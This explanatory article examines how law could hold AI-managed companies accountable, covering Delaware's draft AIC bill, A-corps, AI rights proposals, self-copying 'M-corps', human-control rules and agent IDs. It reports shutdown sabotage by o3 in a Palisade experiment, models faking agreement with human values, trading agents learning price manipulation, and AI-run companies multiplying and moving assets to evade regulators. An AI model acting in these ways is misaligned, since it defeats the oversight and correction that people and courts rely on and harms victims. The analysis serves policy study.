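On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer. He asked for documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he accused the initiative of a "lack of transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer's question about industry is fair, because Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had.

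### Where the Delaware bill stands

Quinn reported that, as of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly. Legislators could take it up when they return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, it needs the support of three-fifths of all members in each house.

If the bill passes, the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. The sandbox could take up to six months to open and would then run for 30 months, so the law and the sandbox could end on the same day. The committee's final report is due within six months of the end of the last test, so legislators might have to decide whether to keep AICs before they have read it. The committee may publish interim reports, but the draft does not require any.

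### Argentina's non-human corporations

A 2026 proposal in Argentina, which President Javier Milei supports, would create "non-human corporations". As in Delaware, the degree of human accountability would depend on whether each company needs an owner, whether that owner has to be a person with money, and what happens when the owner leaves. A rule that let a company continue without an owner would go further than Delaware's draft, which dissolves an AIC as soon as it has no member.

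Even if Argentina adopted such a rule, a company with no owner and no human manager should fail banks' ownership checks under the FATF standard, which Argentina has agreed to follow. If the company registered to do business in an American state, it would also have to report its beneficial owners to FinCEN, unlike a company formed in the United States.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts would probably let Argentine law decide who may manage such a company. An American victim of a house fire could still sue the company under local law, but it might own nothing in the United States.

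An Argentine corporation could also be involved in a Delaware AIC. It could not be the member, because a member that is not an individual must be a Delaware entity, but it could own a Delaware LLC that was the member. The public certificate would name the LLC, and unless the sandbox committee asked who owned it, anyone looking for a human behind the AIC would have to continue the search in Argentina.

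## Should AI companies answer for themselves, or must a human control each one?

Under Delaware's draft bill, every AI-managed company would have an owner, but that owner could be another company run by software. Scholars disagree about how to address this. Some would hold the AI-run company itself liable, because a court can take its money even if no human was at fault. Others would forbid any company to operate unless a human actually controls it.

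### The A-corp and its signing key

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would manage. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Unlike many American LLCs, an A-corp would have to disclose its owners. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

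Each A-corp would have a digital certificate that works as a signing key. The owner would give the key to a high-level AI manager, which would need it to make a contract, apply for a loan or spend the company's money. Anything done without the key would not legally count as an act of the A-corp. The manager could also give other agents limited permissions. If the heater firm were an A-corp, its manager could let a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 a month on thermostats. If that agent tried to lease a warehouse, the landlord could see that it had no authority.

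If an agent that runs 30 companies placed an order without naming any of them, the key would let the supplier identify the buyer by checking whose certificate was on the order. The key would be less useful when an agent causes harm without making a contract, because an agent can break into a competitor's computers without signing anything, and one trying to avoid blame would not use the key.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib do not expect enough companies to adopt the form voluntarily. They would require it for access to things that agents cannot easily do without, such as American markets and computing power. A cloud company could then refuse to rent servers to an agent without a certificate. This would cover most ordinary businesses, but perhaps not an agent that rented a server in a country without the rule.

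### Thin and thick identity

The A-corp is meant to tie an AI's actions to a human ("thin" identity) and to distinguish one AI actor from another, so that a court can penalise the right one ("thick" identity).

*How to Count AIs* illustrates thin and thick identity with a person who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI asks why the home network has been using a defence contractor's wireless network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Investigators could find the human behind that agent if it had thin identity, and thick identity would also let them tell whether the 17 copies were one actor or several.

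Thin identity is not enough if the human is dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful, wealthy owner cannot check every decision an agent makes. The article compares this to a shop employee who commits a murder. The employer may have no way of knowing about the plan. If the law could punish only the employer, it could not punish the employee, who is best placed to prevent the crime because they can choose not to commit it.

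A penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent cares about. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will readily confess to Betty's crimes and give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter them, a court would have to punish both.

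Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins. In an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, the ones that already resisted shutdown resisted more. This suggests that some models behave as if shutdown matters less when another copy survives. If so, dissolving one heater company might not deter an agent whose copies ran ten others.

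### Would an A-corp respond to a fine?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib do not try to settle philosophically which copies are the same agent. They expect competition for resources to sort agents into coherent companies:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money, energy and especially computing power to achieve it.
2. A-corps would hold these resources, so an AI manager would have good reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and to audit them.
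3. A-corps that trusted the wrong agents would lose their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single actors with stable goals.
4. Fines and damages would take away resources that a surviving A-corp needed, so it would take precautions even if none of its agents cared about the law.

The second step requires more consistency than some agents have shown. Luna, for example, lost track of the staff handbook it had written for Andon Market. An agent that forgets its own rules might also forget why the company paid a fine last year. Better memory could fix this, but the third step would still be slow, and badly run A-corps could hurt many people before they failed.

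The last step does not follow from the others. Competition favours companies that keep their resources, and these need not be the ones that obey the law. Suppose breaking a safety rule saves an A-corp $10,000 each time, regulators catch one violation in ten, and the fine is $50,000. The expected fine is $5,000 per violation, so an A-corp that responded perfectly to incentives would break the rule and grow faster than its law-abiding competitors. A fine of more than $100,000 would deter it, but only if it had that much money and could not move the money out of regulators' reach first.

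LoPucki wanted to ban companies run by software because he expected them to be most useful to criminals. *How to Count AIs* argues for such companies because they give the law assets to seize from AI agents that would otherwise have nothing to lose. Who is right may depend on how much a company owns, because liability is a weaker deterrent when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem.

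There is some evidence that AI models respond to incentives. The three authors built an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the expected legal consequences change. The simulation shows that a model can take account of a fine when a scenario draws attention to it, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that has run a business for months and has thousands of other things to consider. The article also cites a 2025 study by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade stocks learned to drive up prices and then sell, without being told to. Those agents learned to pursue profit during training, so the study does not show that a fine would change their behaviour afterwards.

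Even A-corps that obeyed the law could become so rich that people lost influence over the economy. The A-corp proposal depends on voters to set limits, which governments could enforce more easily because they could tax each company, revoke its licence or confiscate its assets. But owners who lived off the profits would have a reason to oppose those limits.

### Could rights for AI systems make people safer?

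In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein make a more ambitious proposal, which is to give artificial general intelligence (AGI) the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. They define AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks and can carry out long-term plans. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, whether or not AI systems are conscious.

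Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap only 40 percent with the developer's, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80 percent. A system that can plan would foresee this and resist, which would give people even more reason to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The following numbers are made up to show how this works. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's:

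| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, the humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, the humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The humans should therefore attack in both cases, and so should the AI, which leaves each side with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both stayed peaceful.

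Salib and Goldstein argue that legal duties alone would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little to fear from further punishment. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only by making people worse off. The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because if one destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue.

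Small contracts are different because a court can enforce them and both sides gain. People might provide computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, then trade again. Suppose each side gains 1 from trade every year that peace lasts, and values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's. The gains add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Peace is now worth 13 to each side. A successful attack is still worth 5 because it ends the trade, so neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner.

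Trade does not remove the danger completely. In this example, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it would get 1 instead of 0. If q is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, peace is the better choice when 13q > 5q + (1 − q), which means q is above one in nine, so very little trust is enough when trade is this valuable. But if all future trade were worth less than 2, attacking would again be the better choice whatever the other side did. Attacking would also be more attractive if the winner could take by force what it used to buy.

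The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. Suppose an AI system could inspect a warehouse in ten minutes, but earns $1,200 an hour designing medicines. The inspection would cost it $200 in lost earnings, so it should pay a person $50 to do it. But if the system could have a copy of itself do the inspection for $2 worth of computing power, it would no longer have a financial reason to hire the person. People would keep this advantage only as long as computing power stayed scarce.

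The heater firm already has all three of these rights because it is an LLC, but its AI agent does not benefit from them in the way the argument requires, because the firm's owner can take the profits or close the firm. Salib and Goldstein accept that contracts would be worthless to AI systems that could not keep what they earned. The same problem would arise for A-corps. The more freely an owner could withdraw an A-corp's money, the more control the owner would have, but the less its AI manager would gain from peaceful trade and the less reason it would have to value it.

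Other proposed rights for AI systems would restrict human control much more. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems will fake agreement with human values if people force those values on them but deny them the same protection. It therefore proposes giving AI systems legal personhood and a right against interference without their consent. A court could not easily stop the heater firm's agent if it had such a right, but could still stop it if it had only the right to make contracts.

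### Machine corporations that copy themselves

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre reject both kinds of rights. They argue that almost any right for AI, including the right to operate through a company without humans, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They call a company run only by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp.

Their first objection, which LoPucki also raised, is that nobody in an M-corp can go to prison. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, explains that an M-corp risks at most a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A competitor run by humans must also consider the chance that one of them will go to prison. Hoel and Aguirre therefore agree with Arbel, Goldstein and Salib that AI-run companies will respond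 to money, but disagree with them about whether taking money away is enough to deter these companies.

Prison is a useful additional penalty because a company cannot treat it as a business expense. The threat is strongest in a small firm, where prosecutors can easily show who made a decision. In a large company, managers may avoid prison because prosecutors cannot prove what each of them knew. The advantage that Hoel and Aguirre see in human-run companies is therefore somewhat smaller in practice.

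Their second objection is that M-corps could multiply. In their scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. This resembles what computer security calls a Sybil attack, in which one actor pretends to be many, except that each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

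*Human Indignity* (2018) anticipated part of this scenario. It describes a company that avoids responsibility by creating a second company that carries out a goal, legal or not, and then ceases to exist.

The Marshall Islands requires a human to take part in each decentralised organisation, so the group would need willing participants or false names. The group would also struggle to move a warehouse or a bank balance that a court had already frozen. The scenario is more realistic for businesses that own only software and cryptocurrency, and for places where registering a company takes minutes.

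The A-corp partly addresses the problem of copying. If 1,000 A-corps had the same owner, the public record would show it. The example of the twins also suggests that a court should treat companies with a shared goal as one actor. But the group could register each company to a different nominee. The court would then need other evidence of a shared goal, such as identical instructions or frequent transfers between the companies.

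Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, also warns that an AI running a company inherits all the rights that companies have accumulated over centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections. Legally, these rights belong to the company, as they do when a human is its chief executive. But whoever manages the company decides how to use them, and an AI agent could direct the political spending of hundreds of companies at once.

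AI developers already use such rights to defend themselves. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes Character.AI's response to a wrongful-death lawsuit over its chatbot. The company argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability did not apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. A company can therefore try to use rights to avoid liability without claiming that its AI is a person.

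### Objections to AI personality

Proposals to treat AI itself as a legal person predate the current agents. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman accepts that legislators could create a new kind of legal person, but does not think anyone has shown that they should.

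Chesterman's main practical objection is that people would shift their risks onto the new legal person. If an AI system had to pay for its own mistakes, its developer or user might not have to. He also points out that AI systems are too varied to form one clear legal category, and that existing legal forms such as companies can meet most practical needs. He would keep responsibility with users, owners and manufacturers.

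The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and has Aguirre as its president, makes a similar point in *Should AIs be people too*. It compares an AI person to a foreign subsidiary. A firm could create an AI person, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when something goes wrong. Military commanders might even try to blame a weapons system for a war crime.

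*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) also warns that rights for robots could protect today's AI industry from legal accountability.

These objections are persuasive against making the heater firm's agent a legal person, because the agent has no money of its own, so the neighbour would gain nothing by suing it. They also apply to ordinary companies, since a firm can already give its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets. An A-corp would cause the same problem unless it had to hold enough capital or insurance.

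*Law at the Speed of AI* objects on different grounds, arguing that AI systems lack the bodies and feelings that make punishment effective against people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would reply that an agent does not need to suffer from a fine, as long as losing the money makes its goal harder to reach. The reply is sound in principle, but it does not help if the agent's goal ends long before the court case does.

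### A human with real control over every company

Hoel and Aguirre want every company that is formed or does business in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national registry of AI agents, with identifiers like number plates that tie each agent to a human supervisor. According to Markovic, they suggest that new FATF standards could make banks refuse M-corps.

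Hoel and Aguirre's rule would go further than the A-corp, which needs an identifiable human owner but not one who runs the business. The retired dock worker could lawfully own an A-corp and would be responsible only for harm he could reasonably have prevented. He could argue that he knew nothing about the wiring, and if that succeeded, the neighbour would depend on the A-corp's own money for compensation. Under Hoel and Aguirre's rule, he would not qualify because he has no real control, and the heater firm could not operate until it found someone who qualified.

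The rule could also slow the copying of companies. Suppose one person can properly supervise five small companies. A group of 1,000 sister companies would then need 200 supervisors, any of whom might talk to the police. At $60,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year. The group could save nearly all of that by paying nominees $300 each instead, so the rule would work only if somebody checked that the supervisors were doing their job.

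Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Singapore's experience with paid nominee directors shows that this gap is serious. A limit on how many companies one person can supervise, like India's limit on directorships, would help, and so would surprise tests in which an official asks the supervisor to explain a recent decision and pause the agent. These tests would not be cheap, and an agent could coach a supervisor who had time to prepare.

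They also leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. Because of the internal affairs doctrine, an American state would have a stronger legal basis for requiring a human controller as a condition of selling dangerous products than for requiring one at every company.

### Suspension, dormancy and number plates for agents

Some proposals would let AI-run companies exist while making them easier to stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) responds to critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous system. The paper distinguishes natural persons, whose basic rights a state may not take away, from companies, which a state creates and can dissolve by following the proper procedure. It therefore describes the off-switch problem as "already solved" for AI-run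 companies.

But dissolving a company does not stop its software, so a court would also have to order the server's owner to stop the agent. A useful way to do this is a reversible suspension, which stores the system's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and its current state. Alexander and Simon prefer suspension to permanent deletion in their discussion of AI systems that might one day deserve the rights of natural persons.

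A court could use the same approach against the heater firm's agent, even though the agent has no rights. If the fire turned out to have another cause, the firm could restart the agent and would have lost only sales. A judge might therefore order a suspension on less evidence than a deletion would need. The stored copy would also preserve evidence for the neighbour's lawsuit. However, suspending one copy would not stop the others, so the court would first have to find them.

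Kurz's identity scheme would automatically suspend a company, treating it as dormant, if its chain of control did not end with a human or another accountable party, such as a fiduciary. This would apply whether the chain consisted of shell companies or machines. Bayern's two companies that own each other would therefore become dormant as soon as the founder left. An agent that could set its own goals would also need a human who could control it while it was running or recover control of it. The scheme would work only if banks and suppliers refused to deal with dormant companies.

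IDs and registries for agents, such as the registry Hadfield and Koh consider, would require less legal change. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. They compare this to aviation, where an ID can identify a particular Boeing 747 and lead to information about other planes of the same type.

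If the heater firm's agent had such an ID, a supplier could see that other instances of the same system had ordered faulty wiring. *How to Count AIs* argues that such a scheme would solve only the thin problem, because a list of instances does not show which of them share goals. Police would still know which provider to call to stop an agent, and a card network could refuse payments from agents without an ID. An agent with a false or borrowed ID would be harder to stop, because the ID would mislead the police.

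### Do agents respond to fines, and can people control what they cannot follow?

Much of this dispute depends on facts that researchers could investigate, such as whether agents reliably avoid fines. If they do, an A-corp with enough capital could be safe even with a passive owner. If they do not, taking a company's money would compensate victims but would not prevent further harm.

Researchers could have agents run simulated businesses for a year, with the fines for violations mentioned only once in a long list of regulations. They could vary the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught, and see whether violations fell as the expected fine rose. In some businesses, the agents should be able to open sister companies and move money to them. If higher expected fines reduced violations only where agents could not move money, legislators would know that fines needed strict capital rules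 to work. The results might still mislead if the agents realised they were in a simulation.

A human may also be unable to control a company whose decisions they cannot follow. Markovic says an M-corp's reasoning could fill millions or even billions of documents. At five minutes each, a million documents would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work to read. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want the decisions of AI systems to be readable in court. They would ban reasoning in formats that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Readable records would help an investigator with a specific question, but nobody could read them all in real time.

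However, a person can stop a company without understanding everything it does. Suppose the heater firm sells 1,000 heaters a week and one in 100 has dangerous wiring. If the owner stopped sales after three weeks, when customers first reported smoke, the firm would have sold 30 dangerous heaters, compared with 260 if an agent ignored the reports for half a year. The owner would need to see the complaints and be able to stop sales without the agent's help, but would not need to know why the agent had chosen the wiring.

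Preventing the first 30 sales would be much harder, because somebody would have to notice the wiring before any heater caught fire. Researchers could test whether owners notice such problems by planting dangerous decisions in an agent's records and counting how many the owners found, with and without help from other AI systems. If owners found most of them, a human-control rule could prevent accidents as well as limit them. If they found few, legislators would have to rely more on product inspections, insurance and spending limits, which don't require the owner to understand the agent's reasoning.
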